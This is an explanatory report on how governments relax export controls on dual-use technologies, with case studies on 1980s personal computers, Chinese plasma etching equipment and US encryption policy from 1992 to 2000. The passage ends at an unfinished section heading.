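# How Restricted Dual-Use Technologies Return to Wider Access: Conditions, Evidence and Timelines

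## How a technology is restricted and how it is released

A dual-use technology is a good, a piece of software or a body of knowledge with both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. Governments, and sometimes developers, restrict such technologies for fear of the harmful uses, and quite often they later relax the restrictions. Re-admission is the return of a restricted technology to wider access, in full or in part, with or without conditions. The United States once classed strong encryption as a munition, but it had removed most of its restrictions by 2000. In the same year it stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an article on national access to advanced AI, treats both episodes as precedents for the control of AI models.

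The usual way to restrict a technology is export control, a legal requirement to get government permission before sending an item abroad. A government can also degrade a service it runs, an agency that funds research can suspend the funding, and a company can decline to sell. Export control has the most detailed rules, and much of the vocabulary for releasing a restricted technology comes from it.

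### Two lists and three departments

Congress has handed much of its constitutional power over exports to the President, who exercises it through several departments. The Congressional Research Service, in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), describes the division of labor. The State Department licenses weapons and other military items, which it enters on the U.S. Munitions List. The Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security, licenses dual-use goods and some less sensitive military ones, which appear on the Commerce Control List. The Defense Department keeps neither list. Its Defense Technology Security Administration reviews many of the applications that State and Commerce receive, and argues the military's position when the departments disagree. (The Treasury runs economic sanctions, and nuclear exports have a system of their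 own.)

The Munitions List is by far the stricter of the two. Any firm that makes, exports or brokers an item on it must register with the State Department and pay a yearly fee, even in years when it exports nothing. Nearly every item needs an export license; as of 2021, the exemptions covered some exports to Canada and to approved users in Britain and Australia. The requirement depends on what the item is, not on how the buyer plans to use it. Congress must also receive 15 or 30 days' notice of larger sales.

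Commerce officials make finer distinctions. Each entry on their list has a classification number, a description and a reason for control, and whether an exporter needs a license can depend on the item, the country, the buyer and the use. The lists differ most in how they treat foreign products with American parts. A foreign manufacturer that builds a single Munitions List component of any value into its product needs State Department approval to move that product from one NATO country to another. For most items on the Commerce list, a foreign seller needs a license only if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of the product.

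An item on neither list may still need a license. Nearly all American goods fall under the Commerce regulations, whether listed or not, and officials can refuse a license for an unlisted product if it is intended for a military use or a known weapons program. Removing an item from a list therefore frees it for most buyers but rarely for all.

### Exports that never leave the country

A company can export a technology without shipping anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2025) defines "export" to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. This part of the definition does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program.

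Technology can be released through ordinary activities. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from an American national laboratory, lists reading plans or specifications, having a conversation, and hands-on training with controlled equipment. These count because, as the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* explains, working in a laboratory is an effective way to pick up sensitive technical information. Citizens, permanent residents and protected persons such as refugees are exempt. For everyone else nationality matters, and the Munitions List is again stricter. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the State Department counts every citizenship a person has ever held, while the Commerce Department counts only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency.

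According to the Congressional Research Service, Commerce reviewed 1,320 applications for deemed exports in 2019, about 4% of all the applications it received, and roughly 44% of these deemed-export applications concerned Chinese nationals. The total is small, but the rule can matter a lot to an individual firm, because a control on "foreign persons" applies to the foreign engineers it employs as well as its customers abroad.

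### Why one country's control is weaker than a shared one

In 1949 the United States and its main European allies began to coordinate their restrictions on trade with the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), whose members could block one another's sales. COCOM lost its purpose when the Cold War ended, and its 17 members shut it down on March 31, 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had 33 founding members in July 1996, including Russia, according to its own history. It has since grown to 42 members, without China, and is much looser than COCOM. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes it as voluntary, with no inspectors or central enforcement. Members agree by consensus on what to include in the common control lists, but each government decides which sales to permit, and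 other members can't veto them.

If only one country restricts a product that others also make, it loses the sale and the buyer gets the product elsewhere. Congress recognized this in the U.S. Code's *Sec. 4811*, which describes multilateral controls as the most effective kind and unilateral controls on widely available items as generally less effective. But allies have not always agreed on what to restrict. During the Cold War, the United States nearly always wanted the tightest controls, while France, Britain and West Germany often seemed more concerned with making exports easier (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

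Some unilateral controls can achieve their purpose even if the buyer finds another supplier. CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, gives the example of refusing to sell police equipment to a repressive government, which signals condemnation even though the government may well buy the equipment elsewhere. When a control is meant to stop a buyer from getting an item, CNAS suggests an agreement among the few countries able to make it if a larger multilateral body moves too slowly.

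Requiring consensus slows changes to the Wassenaar list. The law firm Akin, in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025), reports that Russia has consistently vetoed additions since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The European Union has responded by adding entries to its own list. Presumably one member could also block a deletion, but that would matter less than it sounds, because a government that wanted to release a listed item could still grant licenses for it.

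### Seven ways to ease a control

Removal from a list is the most complete form of release, but it often leaves other restrictions in place. The clearest recent example involves a country, though the mechanism is the same for a product. On February 3, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed Cambodia from its list of countries under an American arms embargo. Mondaq's *Bureau Of Industry And Security Issues Final Rule Removing Cambodia* reports that Cambodia stayed on a second list of restricted destinations and that controls on military buyers there still applied.

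Officials can also transfer an item to the milder list. Under a reform that President Obama launched in 2009, the government moved parts and components it judged less sensitive from the Munitions List to the Commerce list. In 2013 Commerce created a group of entries, the "600 series", to receive such military items. Most of these items still needed a license for every country except Canada unless an exception applied, and embargoed countries still faced a general policy of refusal. But the combined yearly caseload of the State and Commerce Departments fell from 104,133 in 2010 to 71,294 in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service. State's caseload fell by 56.2%, while Commerce processed 54.6% more licenses.

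Many entries on a control list set a performance threshold, such as a computing speed, above which the control applies. Raising the threshold releases everything below the new level at once, without a judgment on any particular product. The European Union did this for several kinds of industrial goods in its list update of November 2026, which the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) summarizes. The same update tightened the thresholds for chips. The EU already controlled chips with a "total processing performance", a measure of peak computing power, of 6,000 or more. It now also controls data-center chips rated between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance density, the rating divided by the relevant chip area in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. The new control therefore covers a data-center chip rated at 3,000 with 500 square millimeters of relevant area (a density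 of 6), but not one with the same rating and 600 square millimeters (a density of 5).

A license exception leaves the item on the list but lets exporters ship it without an individual license if they meet stated conditions. One such exception, the Strategic Trade Authorization, came out of the same Obama-era reform and covers certain exports to two tiers of low-risk countries. The exporter must tell the foreign buyer how the item is classified and get a written statement that the buyer understands the terms and will follow them. The terms still apply if the buyer later sends the item to another country.

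Permission for named users is narrower still. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the AI developer Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license for specified exports. The letter barred Anthropic from giving foreign persons access to its Mythos and Fable models without a license. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a second letter two weeks later lifted the requirement for the more specialized model, but only for certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

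Under case-by-case licensing, the control stays in force but officials become more willing to grant licences. Many restricted exports face a presumption of denial, meaning that applicants should expect a refusal. Officials can lift the presumption for some purposes and judge each application on its merits. By 2021, the United States had a presumption of denial for exports to Russia of items controlled for missile or nuclear reasons, but it still reviewed certain applications for civil space cooperation and commercial launches individually. This is the least predictable of the seven methods, because one administration can approve many applications and the next almost none under the same rule.

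A sunset is a date on which a restriction or a permission ends unless someone renews it. Congress put sunsets into its export control laws for decades, but they released very little. When the Export Administration Act of 1969 lapsed in 1976, President Ford kept the controls in place under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Later presidents did the same with a newer emergency statute, and the whole dual-use system relied on emergency powers from 1994 until 2018, apart from ten months in 2000 and 2001. The act Congress passed in 2018 has no expiry date. On this record, a sunset frees a technology only when nobody who could restrict it under another law wants to do so.

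### Five questions for every case

These mechanisms can look similar in their written rules but work very differently, so for each case it helps to ask who decides, on what evidence, under what conditions, how fast, and how the decision can be reversed.

**Who decides** often depends on which department handles the case. The Secretary of Commerce decides on ordinary dual-use licenses, but State, Defense and Energy may each review an application and appeal a decision they disagree with, first to a committee of officials, then to assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet members and finally to the President. The office an official works in can matter as much as the official's rank. In 1985 the Reagan administration took export licensing away from the part of the Commerce Department that promotes exports, so that one office would no longer do both jobs.

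**On what evidence** officials release a technology varies widely. They may rely on a technical assessment of the item, on checks of the buyer, or on a finding of foreign availability, the legal conclusion that buyers can get enough of a comparable item from non-American sources to make the control ineffective. They may also release something for reasons unconnected with its risks. For example, the change for Cambodia carried out a policy that the White House had announced alongside a trade agreement.

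**Under what conditions** covers what the exporter or user must do in return. Conditions may limit who receives the technology, what they use it for and whether they can pass it on. They are of little use unless someone can check compliance. For physical goods, American officials, including embassy staff, inspect some buyers before a license is granted and some shipments after they arrive.

Commerce has nine days after registering a license application to grant it, refuse it, return it, ask for more information or send it to other departments. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that does not reply is treated as having no objection. The departments must resolve any dispute within 90 days of registration, although requests for information can pause the count and a case that reaches the President has no deadline. The State Department had no general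 time limit for license decisions until 2008, when President Bush ordered it to decide within 60 days, with six exceptions. These deadlines do not apply to changes in the control lists themselves.

**Decisions can be reversed** in either direction. When Commerce denies an application, it must tell the exporter why and what changes might lead it to reconsider. The exporter can also appeal, sometimes by showing foreign availability. A government can also reverse a release quickly. The army seized power in Burma on February 1, 2021, and by March 8 Commerce had moved the country from a group exempt from licenses for certain goods to one that needed them. Restrictions can be withdrawn quickly too. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that put the weights of the most advanced closed AI models (the learned numbers that make a model work) under export control for the first time.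 The Trump administration rescinded it in May, before its main obligations took effect. Recalling goods or knowledge that have already reached a buyer is much harder, and no license procedure provides for it.

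## Personal computers and chip-making tools: release because others sell the same thing

American export law contains one detailed test for releasing a restricted technology, based on whether buyers can get the same thing elsewhere. Part 768 of the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, sets out the test. Until the early 1970s, the law let the government restrict an export whether or not other countries sold it, according to *Export Controls* (1988), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. In 1977 Congress told the President to stop restricting products that were available elsewhere, unless national security required it. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that a 1988 amendment went further, barring national security controls imposed by the United States alone on any item with foreign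 availability.

Part 768 applies only to national security controls. If officials also restrict an item for foreign policy reasons, that restriction can survive a finding of foreign availability. (Rules on satellite images also take account of comparable foreign supply, through a procedure of their own.)

### The four criteria and the procedure

To qualify for release, an item must be available in fact, from a non-US source, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality. An item is available in fact to a country if the country makes it or can get it from a third country. A non-US source is a supplier outside American jurisdiction. Comparable quality means the foreign item has the characteristics named in the control list entry and resembles the American one in function, technological approach, performance, service life and any other feature that led officials to control it.

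Sufficient quantity is harder to define. In general, it is the amount that makes the American control ineffective. For a "controlled country", a group that includes China and Russia, it is the amount that meets the country's military needs, so that American sales would not add significantly to its military potential. The list of controlled countries is out of date and still includes Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Bulgaria, all now NATO members.

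Anyone may file a claim of foreign availability. The Commerce Department's technical advisory committees may also certify it, though only for controlled countries, and the Secretary of Commerce can open an assessment without a claim or certification. A company that Commerce has refused a license gets 90 days to argue that the buyer can find the item elsewhere. If it succeeds, it receives only the license it applied for, limited to the quantity it requested.

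The evidence can be ordinary, such as sales brochures, trade-press articles, shipping papers or an eyewitness account of a machine at work. It helps to show that a foreign firm displayed the item at a trade fair, or that the country in question isn't trying to buy it in the West. The Bureau usually wants several kinds of evidence for each criterion. It also asks other agencies for intelligence and an analysis of the buyer country's military needs, which a company could hardly supply.

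Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 768.7 Procedures*, the Secretary must decide an outside claim within four months of opening the assessment and announce the result within five. The assessment opens only when the Bureau accepts that the claim has enough evidence, so the wait from filing to decision can exceed four months. The Secretary must answer a claim from an advisory committee within 90 days. Assessments that the Secretary opens without a claim have no deadline.

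A claimant can appeal a negative finding. After a positive one, the Secretary must lift the control unless the President issues a national security override, which keeps the control in place because lifting it would harm national security. Nobody can appeal an override, but it lasts six months, and the President can extend it by at most twelve more. During that time, the government must negotiate with the supplying countries to cut off the supply. If the talks fail, the Bureau must release the item.

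Releases to controlled countries also go to allies for review, because the United States shares those controls with them. Commerce drafts a proposal and the State Department submits it to them. Part 768 still refers to "the former COCOM regime", which had four months to respond. Tech Monitor reported in the early 1990s that the United States had to act alone if COCOM had not agreed by then.

When the Secretary removes controls on an item because of foreign availability, the Secretary must also remove them on similar items that do not exceed it in performance or in the other attributes that led to the control. Without this requirement, an exporter could need a license to sell a slow computer but not a fast one.

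### AT-class computers, 1989

The IBM PC AT was a desktop computer built around Intel's 80286 processor. In the mid-1980s COCOM's members agreed to lift export controls on simpler machines, such as the Commodore 64 and the Apple IIe, but kept them on the AT and Apple's Macintosh, as *Computer Export Rules Due* reported at the time. By August 1987 the U.S. Commerce Department was surveying the world supply of 16-bit computers at the request of American manufacturers, who complained that foreign machines had made the controls meaningless (Lachica, 1987, *U.S. Mulls Easing 16-Bit Computer Export Controls*). That October COCOM lifted controls on some 16-bit machines, but evidently not on the AT class.

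Press accounts give no date for a petition on the AT. The Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Raps Easing of Computer Curbs to Soviets* (1989) described an 18-month review by several agencies, so the review probably began around January 1988. Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher announced the result on July 18, 1989. The Christian Science Monitor's *US Eases Curbs on Computer Exports to East Bloc* (1989) reported that he had found foreign availability for a broad range of desktop computers, including AT-compatible machines and the Macintosh Plus.

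The evidence on the first two criteria was strong. Commerce officials knew of AT-compatible machines assembled in Hungary and Czechoslovakia, inside the bloc the control was meant to keep them out of. Mosbacher counted 70 vendors in 11 countries outside COCOM, according to *Removing Controls on PCs Revives Worries on Exports* in AIP's *Physics Today*. Suppliers included Taiwan, India, Brazil and China. Quality was not much of an obstacle, since many foreign machines were clones built to run the same software as IBM's. The press accounts give no estimate of how many computers the Soviet military needed, but a shortage seems unlikely with 70 vendors.

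Defense Secretary Dick Cheney publicly objected the next day, saying the decision would give the Soviet bloc "significant capabilities they do not now possess". Current and former Pentagon officials worried that large networks of these computers could help with research and military logistics. The dispute was partly about the facts, because if the Soviet bloc lacked these capabilities, the foreign machines were either too few or not good enough to meet the criteria. A formal change of policy would have required the Pentagon's agreement, but Mosbacher, as Commerce Secretary, could make a finding of foreign availability on his own, and the White House backed him.

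The allies were easier to persuade, since the United States had been the only COCOM member opposed to such sales. Some European governments wanted to free more than Mosbacher had announced, and the final order, which took effect on August 15, was a compromise. *U.S. Adds Laptop Computers to Listing Of Products That Can Be Sold* (Lachica, 1989) reported that the order added laptops, which the Pentagon had kept out of the July version, and a more capable IBM desktop. Exporters could ship only complete systems to the Soviet bloc, not components, and main memory could not exceed 39 megabits (just under 5 megabytes). Military versions and certain graphics workstations stayed under control, as did sales to Libya, Cuba and Vietnam.

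Foreign supply was probably not the only reason for the decision. A week before the announcement, President Bush had visited Poland and Hungary and promised to open up trade in high technology. The release lasted, and controls later loosened further. The United States proposed freeing most off-the-shelf personal computers, according to a White House document published by The American Presidency Project, and in June 1990 COCOM took many mass-market computer products off its list.

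### Plasma etching equipment, 2014–2015

Plasma dry etching uses an electrically charged gas to cut circuit patterns into a silicon wafer. Anisotropic equipment cuts mainly straight down, which keeps very small features distinct. Exporters needed a license to send a machine to China if it was designed for features of 65 nanometers or less and its etch varied by no more than 10% across the wafer (measured at three standard deviations). Chips made with this equipment go into mobile networks and microprocessors, but also into radars and satellite communications.

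SEMI, a trade association for chip-industry suppliers, filed a claim on July 16, 2014 that Chinese firms were making comparable machines in sufficient quantity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014) opened the case on September 8 and gave the public 15 days to comment. The Bureau asked for the names of Chinese manufacturers and models, production and sales figures, any tests of the Chinese machines, and estimates of the control's cost to American companies.

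Officials then visited a company in China that made etching machines meeting the control's specifications, and a foundry there (a factory that makes chips for other firms) that was using a Chinese-built machine. On February 9, 2015, the Federal Register (2015) published the finding that the equipment met all four criteria. The visit to the manufacturer addressed availability and source, because the machines were made in China, and the visit to the foundry provided evidence that they worked in commercial production. The notice gives no production figures and names neither company, so an outsider cannot check the finding on quantity.

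The finding came almost seven months after the petition and five months after the formal opening, which is about what the rules allow. But it did not lift the license requirement. The American control implemented an entry on the Wassenaar list, and deleting that entry required the other members' agreement, so Commerce sent the State Department a proposal to delete it. In 1989 the allies already wanted the release, and the process took four weeks from the announcement.

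The finding covered one kind of machine and did not stop the government from later restricting chip-making equipment more broadly. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security imposed new controls on such equipment for China. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) justifies them as necessary to restrict China's military modernization and its ability to violate human rights.

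### How often the test has released anything

Commerce had opened 35 assessments by July 1987, according to GAO, and had finished nine of them.

| Status in July 1987 | Assessments | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Released because of foreign availability | 2 | Automatic wafer saws; a type of infrared laser detector |
| No license needed under the existing rules | 3 | Floppy disks; two kinds of spectrometer |
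| No foreign availability found | 4 | Chip-patterning (mask alignment) systems; Winchester disk drives; aerial film; digital office switchboards |
| Unfinished | 26 | Various |

Only two of the 35 cases had led to a release, though the program was young and Commerce had opened 13 of them since January of that year. A few more releases followed within months, including some ship propellers and, for trade outside the Soviet bloc, certain precision grinding machines. Still, GAO's *Implementation of the Foreign Availability Provisions of the Export Administration Act* (1987) reported that the 1985 amendments, which Congress had intended to reduce the number of controlled products, had not done so.

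Delay was a large part of the problem. The nine finished cases took an average of 16 months, against a standard of 90 days, and one unfinished case had been open for 47 months. GAO blamed the difficulty of getting information about foreign products and Commerce's reluctance to publish findings that the Defense Department disputed. Defense often disputed positive findings but had never opposed a negative one. It asked for a presidential override in four cases, and the President refused in at least three of them. Company officials told GAO that industry would not actively use the program unless it led to releases.

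GAO's count stops in 1987, and later records are patchy. The Federal Register (1994) mentions a positive finding that January for some telecommunications equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Annual Report* (2008) records one new assessment for the year. The bureau's page about the program lists notices from only one case, the etching equipment. These records are too incomplete to give a total, but they suggest that the test is now rarely used.

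### A failed control and a safe release

All four criteria concern supply. None depends on how much harm an item could do or whether anyone has found a way to limit that harm, so a very dangerous item could qualify if enough foreign firms sold it. The override lets the President weigh the danger, but for 18 months at most. The quantity criterion comes closest to addressing risk, since it depends on whether American sales would strengthen a rival's military. But it measures supply against the needs of a whole army. A terrorist group might need only one machine, so making one easier to buy could matter a lot.

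Defenders of the test can reply that if a Soviet ministry could buy a clone from Taiwan, banning IBM from selling it a computer cost IBM money and protected nobody. Mosbacher argued that dropping restrictions that scientists and businesspeople considered futile would strengthen the rest of the system. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991), whose panel examined the AT decision, similarly concluded that restricting uncontrollable products hurts American firms, damages the credibility of other controls and wastes government resources.

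This reply is convincing when the foreign product is as good and as plentiful as the American one, but that can be hard to establish. The subpanel called the assessment procedure "seriously flawed", partly because terms such as "sufficient quantity" had no satisfactory working definition and each agency could interpret them to suit its own concerns. It proposed that computer hardware be classed as a commodity and released from control if it met six of eight conditions. These included cumulative production of at least a million units, a price below $25,000, a volume under one cubic meter and suppliers in at least two countries outside COCOM. AT-class computers passed easily. The subpanel also wanted controls to expire after a period based on price, from two years for a product costing $4,000 or less to ten years for one costing $1 million or more, unless an agency objected. Officials could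 check these conditions more easily than they could assess an army's needs, but a cheap, mass-produced item may still be harmful, and agencies would have had to object to keep such items under control.

Part 768 excludes from the test the encryption items that President Clinton moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce list by an order in November 1996. Surveys of foreign encryption products could therefore support the case for release but could not force the government to act under this procedure.

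## Encryption products: from weak keys to general release, 1992–2000

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks use it to move money and online shops use it to protect card numbers, but it can also hide a conversation from the police or an intelligence agency. For decades the United States controlled it as a munition. The foreign availability test did not apply to it, so officials decided for themselves when and how to loosen the rules. They did so in steps over about eight years, and until the last step, permission for most exports depended on the length of the key.

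### Key length

A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. An attacker who knows the algorithm but not the key can try every value until the message becomes readable. Cryptographers call this a brute-force search, and each extra bit in the key doubles the work it requires.

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a January 2001 history of the policy debate, reports that it took 3.5 hours to break a 40-bit key in January 1997. If that was long enough to try all 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, the rate was about 87 million keys a second. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits, so trying every 56-bit key at the same rate would take 2¹⁶ (65,536) times as long, or about 26 years.

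| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 87 million a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 3.5 hours |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 26 years |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6,700 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²³ years |

On average an attacker finds the key halfway through the search, and several machines can share the work. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study of encryption policy, assumed that processing speed doubles every 18 months at the same cost, which makes a search about 1,000 times faster every 15 years. On that assumption, a key loses one bit's worth of protection every 18 months, and a 56-bit key takes 24 years to become as easy to find as a 40-bit key is today. A fixed limit on key length therefore gets stricter over time, because the strongest product a company may export protects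 its buyer less each year.

The 56-bit length came from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the federal government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. IBM had developed the cipher with a 128-bit key, then shortened the key after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Critics suspected that the agency wanted a cipher it could break. A congressional review concluded that IBM had made the changes freely. According to the National Research Council, some of the agency's suggestions seem to have strengthened the cipher against an attack that few outsiders then knew about. But the shorter key weakened it. DES spread anyway, and by the mid-1990s it protected a large part of the world's financial system.

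### Forty bits for export

Until 1996 the State Department licensed nearly all encryption as a munition, with advice from the NSA. Software companies got some relief from an arrangement, generally dated to 1992, that let mass-market programs using RC2 or RC4 move to the Commerce Department's list through a fast procedure if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Stronger products usually needed a State Department license, although the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that some DES software could go to financial institutions and U.S.-controlled foreign subsidiaries.

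No law limited the encryption Americans could use at home. But most companies did not want to build a separate, weaker version for export, so the export limit also weakened the encryption they sold in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration used export controls to influence the domestic market partly because it doubted that it could get domestic restrictions adopted.

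The government also wanted a more lasting solution than weak keys. In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that encrypted calls with DES, and officials feared a mass market in phones they could not tap. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting calls with a classified algorithm. Two government agencies would each hold part of every chip's key and release it to investigators with legal authority. Nearly all the written comments opposed the proposal, but the government adopted it in February 1994 as a voluntary standard, mainly for its own telephones.

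Industry objected mainly to the government holding the keys, so officials proposed that private companies hold them instead. In 1996 they renamed the idea from "key escrow" to "key recovery," which drew attention to its benefit for users who lose their keys. In a key recovery system, a third party (or sometimes a separate office within the user's own company) keeps a spare key, which helps a user who has lost the original and also lets the authorities read the data under a court order.

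### The National Research Council's advice

The National Research Council, which advises the government on scientific questions, published its study of encryption policy in May 1996. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had clearance to see secret material, and those 13 concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without seeing that material. This mattered because officials often defended the controls on grounds they said they could not disclose.

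The committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually but keeping some of them. It thought strong encryption would inevitably spread, since export controls can slow the spread of products but cannot contain knowledge. It also expected tight limits on American products to encourage foreign firms to fill the gap, leaving the government knowing less about the encryption in use around the world. However, it warned that ending the controls would not guarantee foreign sales.

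Its main proposal was to make products with 56-bit DES easy to export, with no time limit and no requirement for key recovery. Vendors would have to give the government their full technical specifications, including source code if necessary, under a nondisclosure agreement. This would save intelligence agencies the expense of working out how each product operated, without weakening well-designed products, whose security depends on keeping the key secret rather than the design. The committee also wanted the 56-bit threshold to rise periodically. Companies on an approved list could buy stronger products if they agreed to hand over readable text on lawful request.

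The committee acknowledged that this would hamper intelligence agencies, which collect large volumes of unencrypted messages and pick out the interesting ones. If most traffic were encrypted, even with weak keys, the agencies would find it much harder to tell which messages were worth the effort of breaking. The committee judged that better security for everyone else outweighed this loss, and that the agencies would at least be facing a cipher they had known for 20 years. It also predicted that DES would probably be good enough for most purposes for another decade, because only highly motivated and well-funded organizations could break it, but this prediction proved wrong within about two years.

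### Fifty-six bits in return for key recovery

On October 1, 1996, Vice President Gore announced a policy that adopted the committee's 56-bit threshold but added the time limit and the key recovery condition that the committee had left out. Clinton's order followed on November 15, and the Federal Register (1996) published the rule on December 30. Commercial encryption moved to the Commerce list, encryption designed for military use stayed on the Munitions List, and the Justice Department gained a vote on encryption export policy.

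Under the rule, a product needed a one-time government review before its first export, and later exports needed no new license. Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could pass the review in seven days. A product with key recovery could have a key of any length, but the exporter normally had to name an acceptable agent to hold the spare keys. A product with a 56-bit key and no key recovery could be exported only until December 31, 1998, and only if its maker submitted a plan for developing or marketing key recovery products. Officials would check the maker's progress against the plan every six months and could decline to renew the permission. After 1998 the maker could still support its existing customers and sell them reasonable additional quantities under license, but it could not sell the 56-bit product to new customers.

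The government released 56-bit encryption temporarily and used the release as a bargaining tool. In the order, Clinton also gave two reasons why foreign supply would not be enough to end the controls. He had determined that exports could do harm even if buyers could find comparable foreign products, and that officials could not discuss the facts about foreign supply in public or in court without revealing secrets.

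Companies had submitted 40 plans to the Bureau of Export Administration (renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2002) by the end of September 1997, some of them from the largest American hardware and software makers. The bureau had approved 32 and rejected none, according to *Encryption (Section 742.15)*, its review of the controls for 1997. But only eight companies had submitted key recovery products for review, and four of those products had passed.

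### Exceptions for banks, subsidiaries and insurers

The government first dropped the key-recovery requirement for banking. In May 1997 the Commerce Department said it would allow software of any key length for home banking and other financial transactions, without key recovery. It reasoned that the law already required banks to keep and disclose transaction records, and that banks had consistently given investigators the information they were entitled to. Investigators could therefore get what they needed from the bank without a spare key. Makers of general-purpose encryption for use between banks still had to promise a product with key recovery.

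In July 1998 the department finished guidelines for exports to financial institutions in 45 countries. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption (Section 742.15)* for 1998, the guidelines covered the world's 100 largest banks and almost 70% of the world's financial institutions.

Gore announced a wider release on September 16, 1998, and the rule appeared on December 31, the day the two-year permission ran out. It created License Exception ENC and moved into it the existing permissions for financial products and for banks, previously part of the license exception for key recovery products (Federal Register, 1998). Companies could now export 56-bit products to any buyer outside seven countries the United States listed as supporters of terrorism (Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria). These exports required a one-time review but no key recovery plan. Stronger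 products could go to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and to insurers, health bodies and online merchants in 46 listed countries, with some limits on how the merchants used them.

In the same month, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000), members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to remove products with keys of 56 bits or less from their shared control list. They also agreed to control mass-market encryption software with keys longer than 64 bits. Until then, any member could let its companies export such software with keys of any length. American officials had wanted to close this gap because it let foreign companies sell products that American companies could not.

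### Any key length, after one review

On September 16, 1999, a year after Gore's announcement, the administration dropped the key-length limit and the key recovery condition. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put the new policy into effect on January 14, 2000. Once the bureau had reviewed a product, a company could export it with a key of any length to any non-government buyer outside the seven countries.

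For the review, the company described its algorithms and key lengths, explained how the product prevented users from altering its encryption, and sent a second copy of the request to an office at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. Thirty days after the bureau received a complete request, the company could begin selling to non-government buyers unless officials had told it otherwise. The bureau wrote that the review existed to classify products, not to "delay or deny" a sale. The company could later lengthen the key, for example from 56 to 128 bits, without another review if a company official certified in a letter that nothing else in the encryption had changed.

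The review probably served to tell the government how the encryption in circulation worked, which was the purpose the National Research Council had suggested for disclosure. It did not test whether the product was safe to release. Strong encryption is hazardous to an intelligence agency when it works properly, so no examination could remove that hazard.

The main remaining restriction was on sales to foreign governments, which needed a license. Officials could look favorably on applications for civil purposes such as taxes or pensions. The restriction covered central, regional and local authorities and their research institutes, international governmental organizations, and state companies that made or distributed arms. It did not cover banks, utilities, telephone companies, schools, civilian hospitals or broadcasters, even if the state owned them.

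"Retail" products were exempt from this limit, and any buyer outside the seven countries could receive them, including a foreign ministry. To count as retail, a product had to be generally available to the public, for example through shops or high-volume online sales. It also had to be hard for users to alter, usable without much help from the seller, and not customized for the buyer. High-end network equipment did not qualify. Presumably a license requirement for ordinary operating systems or browsers was not worth enforcing because governments could buy them so easily.

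Exporters also had to report twice a year whom they had supplied and in what quantity. They did not have to report free downloads, retail sales to individual consumers, transfers to American subsidiaries, or products with keys of 64 bits or less. Anyone offering a non-retail program for download had to screen out addresses belonging to foreign governments, such as those ending in ".mil". A firm called BMC Engineering told the bureau that controls on internet sales were unenforceable because sellers could not verify who the user was.

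### One-time review in practice

The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) states that in the first months, from January 14 to the end of September 2000, officials processed 680 requests covering 1,077 items with keys longer than 64 bits, and classed 65% of the items as retail. Companies still needed licenses for some exports, but far fewer than before.

| Fiscal year | License applications | Approved | Denied | Returned without action |
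|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1,753 | 1,575 | 13 | 165 |
| 1999 | 1,749 | 1,517 | 20 | 212 |
| 2000 | 1,094 | 842 | 9 | 243 |

In fiscal 1999, the last full year before general release, the bureau approved 87% of applications, worth about $3.7 billion, and denied about 1%, worth $13 million. The low denial rate shows that officials rarely refused the applications they received. It does not show that the control had little effect, because a company that expected a refusal could sell a weaker product or none at all, and neither choice would appear as a denial. Officials also returned over ten times as many applications as they denied, and the figures do not include the reasons.

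In July 2000 the administration announced that exporters could sell to any buyer, including governments, in the European Union and eight other countries without the 30-day wait. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* made the change in October. The change was a response to the European Union, which was freeing encryption trade among its members and some other countries.

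Later rules reduced the paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) let companies classify many products themselves if they registered with the bureau and filed a yearly report. A 2016 rule ended the registration requirement, and a 2021 rule ended the yearly report for most mass-market products. No administration has reversed the general release, but any could have tried, because Congress never wrote it into law. Privacy groups had asked for a statute in 2000 because of this risk.

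### Why the key recovery condition failed

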